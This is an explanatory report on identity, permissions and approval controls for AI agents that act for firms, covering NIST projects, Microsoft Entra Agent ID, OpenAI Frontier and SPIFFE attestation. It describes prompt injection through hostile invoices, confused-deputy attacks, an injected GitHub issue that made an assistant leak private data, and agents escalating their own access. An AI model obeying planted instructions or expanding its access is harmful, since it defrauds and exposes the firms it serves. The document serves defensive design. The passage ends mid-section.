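# Identity, permissions and multi-party approval for AI agents that act for firms

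## What it means for an agent to act for a firm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps itself, using tools and accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent may read a mailbox, change a database record or send money. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. Firms already use identity and access management to decide who may do what on their computers. It covers the accounts, passwords, keys and permissions of employees and ordinary programs, and engineers and standards bodies are now trying to extend it to agents.

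Part of the difficulty is how an agent gets its instructions. When someone clicks a button or fills in a form in ordinary software, the input records fairly exactly what that person wanted. An agent may instead get a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a voice message attached, as South notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online login. The agent has to work out from that material what its task is and how far its authority goes.

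### The invoice agent

Suppose a firm runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order, and pays suppliers on an approved list, up to 5,000 euros per payment. Larger invoices go to a member of staff. These invoices pile up, and after a few months someone proposes raising the cap to 50,000 euros.

When the agent asks for a payment, it identifies itself by an account name, "invoice agent", but this identification is only a claim. Authentication means checking that claim by verifying a credential the account presents, such as a key, certificate or token. Authorization is the decision whether this account may pay this supplier this amount, and an agent that passes every identity check may still lack that permission. The payment system is the relying party here, meaning the system or firm that must decide whether to accept an agent's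 request. South treats authorization as the central question and authentication as the way to establish who is asking. If the agent works for a particular person, the relying party has to authenticate both the software and the person, and to establish that the person meant to give the agent these permissions.

Firms commonly grant permissions through roles and scopes. A role is a named bundle of permissions given to every account that does a certain job. If the firm assigns its agent the role of accounts clerk, the agent gets whatever permissions clerks have, perhaps including the right to add a supplier or edit a supplier's bank details. It needs neither to match invoices. A scope is narrower. It is the set of limits in one credential on which actions are allowed, on which resources, and for how long. A scope for the invoice agent might allow payments to listed suppliers, up to 5,000 euros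 each, for the next ten minutes. The agent's boundary is the full set of limits on it (roles, scopes, spending caps, allowed counterparties, expiry dates).

If the 5,000-euro cap appears only in the model's written instructions, a hostile invoice can contain a sentence that the model mistakes for a newer instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. If the payment system enforces the cap, it will reject a manipulated agent's request for 40,000 euros. But the cap applies to each payment and not to the day's total, so a fraudster who wants 20,000 euros can still send four invoices for 5,000 each.

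### Acting for someone and acting as someone

The quickest way to get the agent running is to give it the head of accounts' login. The payment log then lists her as the payer for both her own payments and the agent's, so nobody can tell them apart afterwards. This is impersonation, which means acting with the principal's credentials so that the record shows only the principal. Delegation means acting for a principal under one's own identity, so that both parties appear in the record. It requires an agent identity, which is an account or identifier that belongs to one agent and is distinct from any person's account. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, with agents proving what their principals have delegated to them while remaining recognisable as agents.

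This is harder than swapping one login for another. The invoice agent, for example, serves a whole department whose members have different permissions. OAuth and OpenID Connect, the usual standards for granting applications access and for logging users in, assume an individual user who gives consent. As of October 2025, South knew of no popular protocol for an agent that several people share. The firm can make the department the principal, but somebody must then decide whose permissions apply.

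Engineers also use the word "attestation" for two different kinds of proof. Workload attestation is evidence from the computing platform about which software is running and where. It can show, for example, that the process requesting the payment credential is the firm's invoice program on its finance server rather than a script on somebody's laptop. An issuer's statement is a signed claim by a recognised body about an agent, person or firm, for example that a particular woman is head of accounts. Neither can replace the other, because the right program can run on the right server without any right to bind the firm, and a genuine statement about the head of accounts is no evidence that the program is the one she approved.

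### One payment against a new limit

Suppose an agent can pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros without a human check. When a listed supplier sends an invoice for 12,000 euros, a member of staff compares it with the purchase order and approves that one payment. Raising the cap to 50,000 euros is a boundary change, meaning a change to the agent's limits rather than an action within them. The person who approves it doesn't look at an invoice, and the approval covers every future payment the agent makes between 5,000 and 50,000 euros until somebody lowers the cap again. The largest possible loss on one unchecked payment rises tenfold.

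The two decisions therefore call for different evidence. To approve the single invoice, the approver needs only the order and the delivery note. To approve the cap, the approver would want to know how often the agent has mismatched invoices, who controls the supplier list, and whether any limit applies to the daily total. A firm may reasonably let one employee approve the payment but require more approvers for the cap. Under multi-party approval, a request takes effect only after a set number of separate people agree to it. Firms usually pair this with separation of duties, which bars whoever requests an action from approving it.

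Some changes to an agent's limits look like clerical work. Adding a name to the supplier list, for example, expands what the agent can do, just as raising its spending cap does. If a firm requires two signatures to raise the cap but lets any clerk edit the list, its controls provide little protection. The worst case is an agent whose role allows it to edit its own limits, because those limits then don't effectively constrain it.

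### Four questions about a payment

Suppose a firm pays 4,800 euros to the wrong company. The firm needs to know who acted, on whose authority, who set the limits on that authority, and who answers for the result.

Account records and workload attestation are evidence of who acted, and a delegation record is evidence of whose authority the agent used. To learn who set the agent's limits, the firm needs a history of changes to those limits with the approvers' names. This history is separate from the payment log, and the firm may not have kept it. Attribution means establishing which account and software took an action, and for which principal. No log can create accountability, which requires an identifiable person or firm to explain the action and bear its consequences. The firm could have a flawless record of an agent paying 4,800 euros for the accounts department, under a cap that two managers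 approved, while each manager regards the resulting loss as the other's responsibility.

An accurate audit log can also mislead. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, describes a scenario from security guidance on agents in which an attacker takes over an agent with excessive permissions and has it approve payments that look legitimate in the log. The account and its permissions are genuine. The log correctly records which account paid, but investigators still have to find out who was controlling the agent.

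### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on AI agents at the center and invited public comment from 5 February to 2 April. Much of their concept paper consists of open questions. They ask whether an agent's identity should last for only one task or stay fixed, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They ask how a firm can issue, renew and revoke an agent's keys, and how it can limit the agent to the access its work requires (least privilege) when nobody can fully predict at deployment what access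 that will be. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how a log can tie that action to a human authorization so that nobody can later deny it.

Booth and colleagues ask whether authorization policies can change dynamically when an agent's circumstances change, such as when it gains access to new tools. This question comes close to the 50,000-euro proposal, but they do not ask who should have to approve such a change.

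The project's first stage covers only use inside enterprises, on the ground that a firm has more control and visibility there over its agents and the systems they reach. Later work may cover external agents from untrusted sources. The first stage therefore covers the invoice agent's dealings with the firm's own payment system, but not with a supplier, for whom the agent is another firm's software. The three suggested use cases, which are everyday office work, security analysis, and software development, do not include payments.

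NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, describes five weak practices. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote both the post and the concept paper, drew these from the public comments and from talks with people in the field.

- **Shared credentials.** People hand their personal or work logins to agents. Fisher and Galluzzo consider this especially damaging where a party must be unable to deny a transaction afterwards, as in finance. They want agents to have identifiers, credentials and entitlements of their own, bound to the user or system that operates them.
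- **Long-lived keys.** An API key is a string that lets its holder call a service. It proves nothing about who the holder is, and developers leave such keys in configuration files and logs. The remedy is short-lived, tightly scoped tokens, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September.
- **Broad access.** Wide roles were a problem before agents. An agent makes them worse because it may try several routes to a goal, and with enough access one of those routes can delete a dataset or a codebase. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a forgotten credential to gain more access.
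- **Local user accounts.** An agent on an employee's laptop often runs under that employee's account. It then impersonates the employee and has the employee's full access, and the firm struggles to keep a central register of its agents.
- **Over-reliance on human approval.** People who face too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. An agent that can ask its user for input may also ask for a password, which leads straight back to impersonation.

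The invoice agent on the head of accounts' laptop, logged in as her, would show most of these at once. The post is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it contains no counts, so it gives no evidence of how common each practice is.

The project has since produced *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a research organisation. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot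 alter. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which is the argument for enforcing the 5,000-euro cap in the payment system.

In a "confused deputy" attack, an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds, for example by sending a hostile invoice to the invoice agent. No single tenet is enough to defend against this. Biometric Update lists the combination needed: delegation, least privilege, policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer, however persuasive the invoice is.

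NIST concedes, in Biometric Update's account, that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The centre intends to run demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, which is wider than the February limit, and then to publish a practice guide with worked implementations. It has not got there yet. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned, after more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

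### How firms run agents now

Counts have to come from surveys, which vendors pay for. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) covers 228 IT and security professionals who answered an online questionnaire from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions. Nothing in the described method suggests that firms were sampled at random. One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. The right-hand column below applies the answers to the invoice agent.

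| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations | What the payment log would list |
|---|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% | The invoice application, perhaps with several agents behind it |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% | An account that other programs also use |
| Dedicated identity for the agent | 36% | The invoice agent |
| A person's identity | 31% | The employee whose login the agent holds |
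| Unsure | 12% | Unknown |

The shares add up to 174 per cent because many organisations use more than one method. The 52 per cent with workload identities may well include firms that also let agents borrow an employee's login. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so a firm with one borrowed login and a hundred dedicated agent accounts would appear in both rows. The finding therefore does not establish the claim in Baron's heading that most agents do not operate as distinct identities.

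Only 32 per cent of respondents could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary describes the other 68 per cent as unable to distinguish them clearly, which is too harsh because that group would include anyone who can distinguish them fairly well. While 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator, only 25 per cent agreed strongly. Strata Identity (2026), another vendor, cites a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 28 per cent could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all environments, and 44 per cent relied on static API keys for agents. I would not take the 69 per cent at face value, since the strong answers in both surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third of firms can attribute agents' actions dependably.

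An agent's limits can come from several sources. When asked how an agent's access is typically determined, 18 per cent of Baron's respondents pointed to the agent's own permissions, 25 per cent to predefined rules or automation logic, and 23 per cent to the permissions of the person making the request. Under that last arrangement, the invoice agent's cap would depend on who started the run. If a director with a 100,000-euro limit started it, the agent's cap would become 100,000 euros without anybody approving the change. About 74 per cent of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need.

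When asked who is responsible if an agent does something unintended, 28 per cent of respondents named security or IT teams, 25 per cent named development or engineering, and 18 per cent named business or product owners. Another 9 per cent said several teams share responsibility, 6 per cent named the user who started the agent, and 15 per cent were unsure. Although 53 per cent of the organisations have a human approve or review sensitive agent actions before they happen, the reported answers on responsibility don't include a category for the person who gave the approval or the person who set the agent's limits.

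## A named account for each agent: Microsoft Entra Agent ID and OpenAI Frontier

Microsoft Entra ID is the directory in which many firms keep their employees' accounts. It checks logins and issues access tokens, the short-lived credentials that a program presents to a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Each organisation has its own area of the directory, called a tenant. Ordinary programs already had accounts there, called service principals. Entra Agent ID, now generally available, adds a type of account for agents. Microsoft says that agents previously had no identity of their own and relied on tools that had identities in the systems they reached.

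At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced that Agent 365, its platform for managing agents, had passed 50 million agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). The company's figure does not show what these agents do or how many are in regular use.

### The objects behind one agent

An invoice agent in Entra needs three objects, plus a fourth if it has to have a mailbox.

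The blueprint is the template for one kind of agent. It describes the agent's purpose and publisher, and it holds the credentials that every agent of that kind uses to sign in. A credential can be a client secret (effectively a password for a program), a certificate, or a federated credential, which lets another trusted system vouch for the program. Within the tenant, Microsoft limits the blueprint itself to creating and removing agent identities.

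The blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside a particular tenant. When a firm buys its invoice agent from a supplier, the supplier keeps the blueprint in its own tenant, and the firm's tenant gets a blueprint principal. Whenever the blueprint creates a new agent there, the firm's audit log records the principal as the creator. The firm can remove the supplier's blueprint from its tenant by deleting the principal.

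The agent identity is the account under which the agent works. A firm with one invoice agent for its French branch and another for its Italian branch would create two agent identities from one blueprint. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). Each agent identity has its own permissions and a unique identifier that Entra generates. People can change its display name, so a payment system should use the identifier to recognise the agent. Microsoft specifies that an agent identity has no credentials of its own. Compass Security, a security-testing firm, tried and failed to add credentials directly to agent identities and blueprint principals.

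The agent user is an optional second account for systems that accept only user accounts. It can receive email and join channels in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. It has a different identifier from the agent identity, so an investigator who wants to find everything the invoice agent did has to search the logs for both identifiers.

Microsoft's products do not always give each agent its own account. In Foundry, its platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one agent identity, and an agent gets its own only when someone publishes it. A firm that lets one of these unpublished agents handle real invoices could not tell from the account alone which of them had acted.

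### From the blueprint to the first access token

If the firm builds the invoice agent itself, the account comes into being roughly as follows.

1. A developer creates the blueprint and names an owner and a sponsor for it, two roles explained below. A tenant setting decides whether any user may do this or only people with certain administrative roles.
2. The developer attaches a credential to the blueprint. Microsoft recommends a managed identity, an account whose keys the cloud platform stores and replaces by itself, and advises against client secrets for agents in real use.
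3. The invoice program signs in with the blueprint's credential and asks Entra to create an agent identity, again with a named sponsor.
4. An administrator consents to the permissions that the agent needs, such as submitting payments.
5. When the agent has work to do, the program presents the blueprint's credential again and specifies which agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an intermediate token that is good only for the next step.
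6. The program presents the intermediate token on behalf of the agent identity and asks for access to the payment system. Entra checks that the token came from this agent's own blueprint, then issues the access token. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* sets out these last two steps.

The access token's subject is the agent identity, so the payment system can record that the invoice agent made the payment. With the borrowed login, it would have recorded that the head of accounts made it.

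Entra can give an agent group memberships, directory roles and permissions on other programs' interfaces, but none of these sets the 5,000-euro cap by itself. The firm can keep the cap in the payment system, or define a permission in Entra such as "pay up to 5,000 euros" and build the payment system to enforce it. If the cap exists only in the payment system, somebody can raise it to 50,000 euros without leaving a trace in Entra's records.

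An agent can also work for a signed-in employee. Microsoft explains that Entra then issues a token carrying the agent's identity and the employee's permissions, so the agent can reach only what the employee may reach. This delegation makes the agent harder to block. Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules on who may obtain a token and under what conditions, applies those rules to the token's subject, which in this case is the employee. A rule that blocks the invoice agent therefore stops it when it works alone but not when it works for a signed-in clerk. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a web page that tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, lists this among the points Microsoft recently clarified.

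### Owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft distinguishes between the people who run the technical side of an agent and the people accountable for its purpose. The table lists each group's main rights as Microsoft defines them, with a later correction on who can re-enable a disabled agent.

| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Developer or IT administrator | Team lead or business owner | The agent's superior in the organisation chart |
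| Required when someone creates the agent | No | Yes | No |
| Can change credentials and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can switch it back on | Yes | No | No |
| Can request more access for it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its user account |

For the invoice agent, the head of accounts would be a natural sponsor and the developer a natural owner. The sponsor decides whether the department still needs the agent and can switch it off if it starts paying the wrong companies, but cannot inspect or replace its credentials. The owner can do both, but under this model is not accountable for the agent's purpose.

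A firm can meet the sponsor requirement without much thought. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor. Groups and guests from outside the firm can also be sponsors, and an agent may have up to 100 sponsors. Naming a group of forty people satisfies the rule but doesn't establish which of them is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

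When a sponsor leaves the firm, Entra transfers the sponsorship to that person's manager. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) lists this among the features that reached general availability around June. Firms can set up workflows that email the manager and any co-sponsors about the change. The transfer prevents a common failure with program accounts, where the last person who understood an account leaves and nobody dares to delete it. However, it guarantees only that the agent has a named sponsor. If the head of accounts resigns, the finance director inherits an agent whose supplier list and error rate he may never have seen, and he would have to study them before he could usefully answer for the agent.

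### How an agent gains access and loses it

An administrator can grant a permission directly to the invoice agent's identity, where anyone who inspects the account can find it. The agent can also inherit a permission from its blueprint if the blueprint lists it as inheritable and an administrator consents to it on the blueprint principal. Compass found that an inherited permission reached the agent's tokens only if both conditions held.

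The blueprint can list inheritable permissions one by one, up to 40 for each of at most ten applications. It can also allow all of an application's permissions, in which case its agents automatically inherit any that an administrator later grants to the blueprint. Microsoft advises firms to start with the explicit list. Under the broader setting, a single consent can expand what 250 agents may do without an edit to any of their accounts.

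It also makes such a change hard to notice. Compass and Datadog both report that inherited permissions do not appear on the agent identity when someone queries it through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read and change data in Microsoft's services. An auditor who looks up the invoice agent's permissions this way may therefore get an incomplete list, and has to check the blueprint and the blueprint principal too to learn what the agent can do.

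Access packages are a more controlled way to grant access. Each is a bundle of group memberships, application permissions and directory roles that the firm can assign for a limited time. The agent's sponsor, its owner or its own software can request a package, and an administrator can assign one directly. Requests go to the approvers the firm has designated for that package, so an agent cannot get more access just by requesting it.

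As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor. She can ask for an extension, which can start a new round of approval, or let the access lapse. If she ignores the message, the agent loses the access. This default is sensible because busy people readily click "allow". However, the end date applies to the package, not to permissions that the agent inherits from its blueprint.

Regular reviews have been slower to arrive. Microsoft promotes access reviews as part of its governance tools for agents, but according to its record of an online question-and-answer session in May 2026, an employee wrote that firms still handled the periodic checks on agents manually. By November, customers could try lifecycle policies in preview, before their general release. These policies let a firm require sponsors to reconfirm periodically that they still need an agent, set a minimum number of sponsors,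 and have Entra act against agents that don't meet these requirements. Gerke, in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, also describes automated lifecycle management as a public preview.

A separate preview policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. This would remove forgotten pilots, but it would not affect a more dangerous agent, such as one that processes invoices every day and has permission to edit suppliers' bank details.

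### What the logs record

Entra's audit log records changes to accounts, and its sign-in log records requests for tokens. In the audit log, creating an agent identity looks like creating an ordinary program account, because Microsoft built agent identities on top of program accounts. Microsoft explains that a field called "agentType" marks the entries that involve agents, but an auditor has to know to look for it. The sign-in log is easier to use because administrators can filter it for agent identities, agent users or blueprints, or exclude agents altogether. A firm that gave every agent an Entra agent account could at least tell agents' sign-ins from people's.

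Neither log records what the agent did with its token. If the invoice agent pays 4,800 euros to the wrong company, Entra's logs can show that the agent obtained access to the payment system that morning. The payment is in the payment system's log, and the invoice that prompted it may be in a mailbox. Somebody has to match these records using the agent's identifier and the time. Microsoft (2026) conceded in a press release of 17 November that organisations often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and an outcome. It also announced work with more than 40 organisations on open standards for such evidence.

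Entra also monitors agents for unusual behaviour, such as a spike in sign-ins, repeated failed attempts or access to an unfamiliar resource. If an administrator confirms that an agent has been compromised, Entra raises the agent's risk level to high, and a Conditional Access rule can block it. These signals are better at revealing a stolen credential than an agent that has been deceived. An invoice agent that has accepted a forged invoice still signs in at its usual time and contacts its usual payment system, so Entra may detect nothing unusual.

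A firm can disable one agent, every agent created from one blueprint, or all agents in the tenant. Microsoft warns that disabling all agents may break existing products and push teams back to less transparent program accounts. The monitoring and blocking tools cost extra. Any Entra customer can create agent identities, but by November, Conditional Access for agents required either an Agent 365 licence combined with certain other plans or Microsoft's larger E7 package.

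### What Compass Security found

Compass tested how much Microsoft restricts agent accounts and published the results in June 2026. In one set of tests, its researcher tried to assign an agent identity 1,041 permissions from 79 applications and services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944.

Six of the permissions that Entra allowed on Microsoft Graph were, in Compass's classification, dangerous enough to threaten the whole tenant. Some had much the same effect as permissions on the blocked list. They are better evidence of danger than the 91 per cent of permissions that went through, because many permissions are harmless and Microsoft had aimed its blocks at powerful ones. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent is harmless because Entra accepted its permissions, and has to judge each permission by what it makes possible.

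In another set of roughly 460 tests, Compass checked who could alter the agent objects. It tried 14 actions, such as adding a credential to a blueprint or a sponsor to an agent identity, using a range of administrative roles, ownership and sponsorship, and 24 different Graph permissions. Sixty attempts succeeded. That low rate is expected, because most of the roles and permissions tested exist for other jobs, and it does not measure how secure the system is. Blueprint owners, and holders of the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role, could carry out every tested action on the blueprint.

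Compass found that sponsors could do almost nothing except add further sponsors. This could still fit Microsoft's description, because Compass did not test disabling or deleting an agent, the two main powers Microsoft gives sponsors. A second discrepancy is harder to explain. Microsoft's management guide lists Cloud Application Administrator as a role that can manage agent identities, but Compass found that holders of this role could not control any of the agent objects. The guide may refer to actions that Compass did not try. Until Microsoft clarifies this, a firm should test the role in its own tenant before relying on it in an emergency.

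The research took about two weeks and did not consider Conditional Access, so a well-configured tenant might stop some of what Compass did. Microsoft was also still changing the product. Two months earlier, The Hacker News (2026) reported, Microsoft had fixed a flaw that let Agent ID Administrators take over program accounts unrelated to agents. The security company Silverfort had discovered the flaw and described it in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*.

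### Whoever controls the blueprint controls its agents

Because an agent identity has no credential, anyone acting as the invoice agent must authenticate through its blueprint. A person who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore act as any agent under it, with all of that agent's permissions. Compass and Datadog both reached this conclusion in June 2026, and it follows from the design rather than a programming error.

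This concentration has two benefits. Nobody can quietly attach a new password to a single agent identity, which Datadog counts as protection against a known way of hijacking program accounts. An administrator can also stop all invoice agents at once by disabling their blueprint. But the blueprint is a single point of failure, because its owner controls the combined permissions of all its agents, even though each agent's permissions may look modest. A firm can reduce the risk by giving the invoice agents their own blueprint, rather than one shared with payroll and customer-record agents, and by protecting the blueprint's owner as carefully as the firm's most powerful administrators.

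With a purchased agent, part of this control lies outside the firm. The supplier's tenant holds the blueprint and its credentials, so the supplier's staff, or someone who has broken into its systems, could sign in as the firm's invoice agent. The firm's log would correctly name the agent but would not show which company's employee was behind it. The firm's sponsor, though formally accountable for the agent, has no say over who at the supplier can access the credential.

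Microsoft has changed several details since the tests. Its documentation used to be inconsistent about whether a sponsor could re-enable an agent, but now allows only owners and administrators to do so. This helps with the invoice agent, because a sponsor under pressure to get suppliers paid cannot undo a shutdown. Firms can now assign custom roles to agents. Administrators can also disable a blueprint in all tenants at once, though this may cause failures for every customer that uses it. As of early November, however, the tracker of Microsoft's documentation listed no change to the rule that credentials belong on the blueprint or to the set of Graph permissions that Entra blocks for agents.

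### OpenAI Frontier

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which large firms build, deploy and manage agents. OpenAI (2026) promised that each "AI coworker", its term for an agent, "has its own identity, with explicit permissions and guardrails." Frontier is meant to cover agents from OpenAI, other vendors and the customer's own developers. HP, Oracle, Uber and State Farm were among the first customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) repeats the claim but does not explain how the identities and permissions work.

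In February, OpenAI offered Frontier only to selected customers and did not disclose its price, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions*. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI revealed little about the system, but adds that firms can control which employees or groups may use each agent.

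The product page as of November is slightly more specific. OpenAI describes a single identity and access management system for employees and agents, in which a firm can limit an agent's access to what each task requires. The company also promises detailed logs of what agents do. This would be a good arrangement for the invoice agent, and in principle better than a standing right to pay.

Neither the announcement nor the product page explains who issues an agent's identity, where its credential is stored, or whether several agents can share one credential. They also don't explain whether a person must sponsor each agent or who may change its permissions. Outsiders such as Compass could test Entra Agent ID because Microsoft publishes its objects and protocols and lets customers create the objects. A firm considering Frontier has to ask OpenAI these questions before it signs, and for now the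 only evidence that every agent has its own identity is OpenAI's own claim.

### ChatGPT workspace agents

OpenAI has published much more about workspace agents, a separate product in which teams build shared agents inside ChatGPT. At the end of April, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) described these agents as reaching other systems through connections to apps such as Gmail or SharePoint. An agent started in ChatGPT can use the connection of the employee who is asking. An agent started in Slack generally relies on a shared connection or one that its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause a run to have each employee log in.

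The difference determines what the other system can record. If a builder connects the invoice agent to the finance system with her own account and colleagues then call it from Slack, the finance system may record every request under her name. That would be impersonation again, despite the product's good controls elsewhere. Administrators can restrict who may publish agents with shared connections, and a firm that cares about attribution has reason to limit that right to a few people.

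Actions that change data in another system require human approval by default, but the builder can change this for an individual agent. Builders can also restrict the values that an agent may send in a request, and administrators can set such restrictions for the whole workspace. If a connected payment app accepts an amount as a parameter, for example, either could cap it at 5,000 euros. A builder can presumably lift a cap she set on her own agent, whereas an administrator's cap applies to every builder in the workspace.

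OpenAI also offers customers a log of every change to every agent, along with each agent's full configuration and a trace of each run. Unlike a payment log, the change log shows how an agent's limits have changed over time, though it records each change only after someone has made it. For agents that write to external systems, OpenAI leaves administrators to define their own rules for review, approval and reversal before a broad rollout.

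## Proving which software holds the account: SPIFFE and OAuth delegation

A client secret, like an API key, works for whoever holds it. If the invoice agent's secret leaks, any script can sign in with it, and the sign-in will appear in the log as the agent's. Workload attestation can avoid this because the program doesn't store a secret. When the program starts, the cloud provider and the operating system supply evidence of its identity, and it receives a credential that soon expires. Entra's managed identities apply a similar idea inside Microsoft's cloud.

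SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is a set of open standards for proving a program's identity in any environment. It defines a format for names, called SPIFFE IDs, such as `spiffe://firm.example/invoice-agent` for the invoice agent. It also defines a signed document that carries the name, called an SVID, and an interface through which a program collects its SVID. SPIRE is the project's reference implementation.

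### From the machine to the process to the document

SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs the identity documents, and a helper program on every machine. The project calls this program an "agent", but it contains no AI model, so we call it a "helper" here to avoid confusion.

An administrator first registers the invoice agent with the server. The registration entry pairs its SPIFFE ID with properties that a process must have to receive that ID, such as a certain user account and file path on the firm's finance machines. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* then follows a program on a machine in Amazon's cloud:

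1. The helper starts, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server.
2. The server checks the document with Amazon. It may look up further details, such as the machine's tags, and then gives the helper an identity of its own.
3. The helper fetches the registration entries that apply to its machine and has the server sign identity documents for them in advance.
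4. The invoice program starts and asks the helper for its identity. It presents no password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, collects that process's properties and compares them with the entries.
6. If they match, the helper hands over the document.

In the certificate form, the document comes with a private key. When the invoice program contacts the payment system, it shows the certificate and proves that it holds the key. The payment system needs only the SPIRE server's public certificate to check this, so the invoice program and the payment system never share a password.

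The strength of the proof depends on what the firm checks. For the machine, the evidence can be a cloud provider's document, a key in a security chip or a one-time token that an administrator types in during installation. The token proves only that somebody who had it set up the machine. For the process, SPIRE can check the user account, the file path or the account assigned by Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Evertrust, a security vendor, adds the digest of the container image, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the packaged software. Checking the digest means that every software update needs a new registration entry, but if the firm checks only the file path, anyone who can overwrite the file obtains the invoice agent's identity.

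A loose entry is a particular risk with agents because many of them can run commands. If the entry requires only a certain user account, a script that the agent starts under that account also matches and can collect the same identity. Controlling who can edit the entries is just as important, because anyone who can edit them can give the invoice agent's name to different software, much as a blueprint owner can in Entra.

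At the end of the month the firm might run five copies of the invoice agent, all of which match the entry and receive the same SPIFFE ID. Any copy can then pay, but the payment log shows the same name for all five. The certificate may not distinguish them either, because the helper serves certificates from a cache and can give the same one to two copies on one machine. A firm that wants to know which copy paid the wrong company has to register the copies separately or log something else that distinguishes them.

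SPIFFE's *About SPIRE* describes the software as production-ready and points to case studies. The closest counterpart to the invoice agent would be SPIRE at a payments company such as Block, which owns Square. But the page doesn't describe Block's production use, so it doesn't show how well SPIRE works there, with or without AI agents.

### What attestation leaves open

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". They distinguish the model (the trained weights) from the agent (a particular set-up of the model with its instructions and tools). The workload is the running process, and SPIRE verifies the identity of only that process.

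Attestation covers the invoice agent's written instructions if the firm packages them in the container image and checks the digest. If the program instead loads them from a database every morning, someone can rewrite them and the agent keeps its identity. When the program calls a model over the internet, the model runs on its provider's machines, and SPIRE has attested only the program that calls it. The invoices arrive after attestation, and the certificate doesn't show whether the agent will next pay a genuine invoice or a forged one.

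In May 2025, security researchers showed that an attacker can steal data without tampering with an agent's identity. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes how they planted instructions in a public issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. An AI assistant with access to the user's account read the issue and leaked data from private repositories. An attestation would have correctly confirmed that the assistant was the right software, running under the right account.

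Special hardware can strengthen part of the proof. In ordinary SPIRE, the helper relies on the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can make the helper report false properties. Confidential-computing processors run a program in memory that the operating system cannot read, and they sign a measurement of what they loaded there.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), a one-author proposal, would let an agent include evidence of what software it is running in its login token. The evidence can be a signed report, called a quote, from a TPM, a security chip that records fingerprints of the software a machine loads as it starts. It can also be a quote from Intel SGX, which fingerprints a program and its initial data inside protected memory. The relying party verifies the signature, compares the measurement with a known-good value, and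 uses a timestamp and a one-time number to rule out old evidence. In principle, a firm could have the hardware measure the prompt file, and even the weights of a model it hosts itself, but someone would then have to keep the list of known-good values current through every update. The proposal also requires the token to name the agent's model, but that name is a text field, and a measurement supports it only if the hardware measured the model. The measurement also doesn't cover input that arrives later, such as invoices.

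How to send this evidence remains in dispute. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet. At its July 2026 meeting, Tirumal Reddy proposed to the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group that programs send the evidence in two new web headers, because attestation tied to an encrypted connection stops at the first proxy. One participant objected that the evidence has to be bound to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability. Reddy replied that a unique number binds the evidence to the request. Another participant thought combining proof of the platform with proof of the key was very complex.

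### One payment through a token exchange

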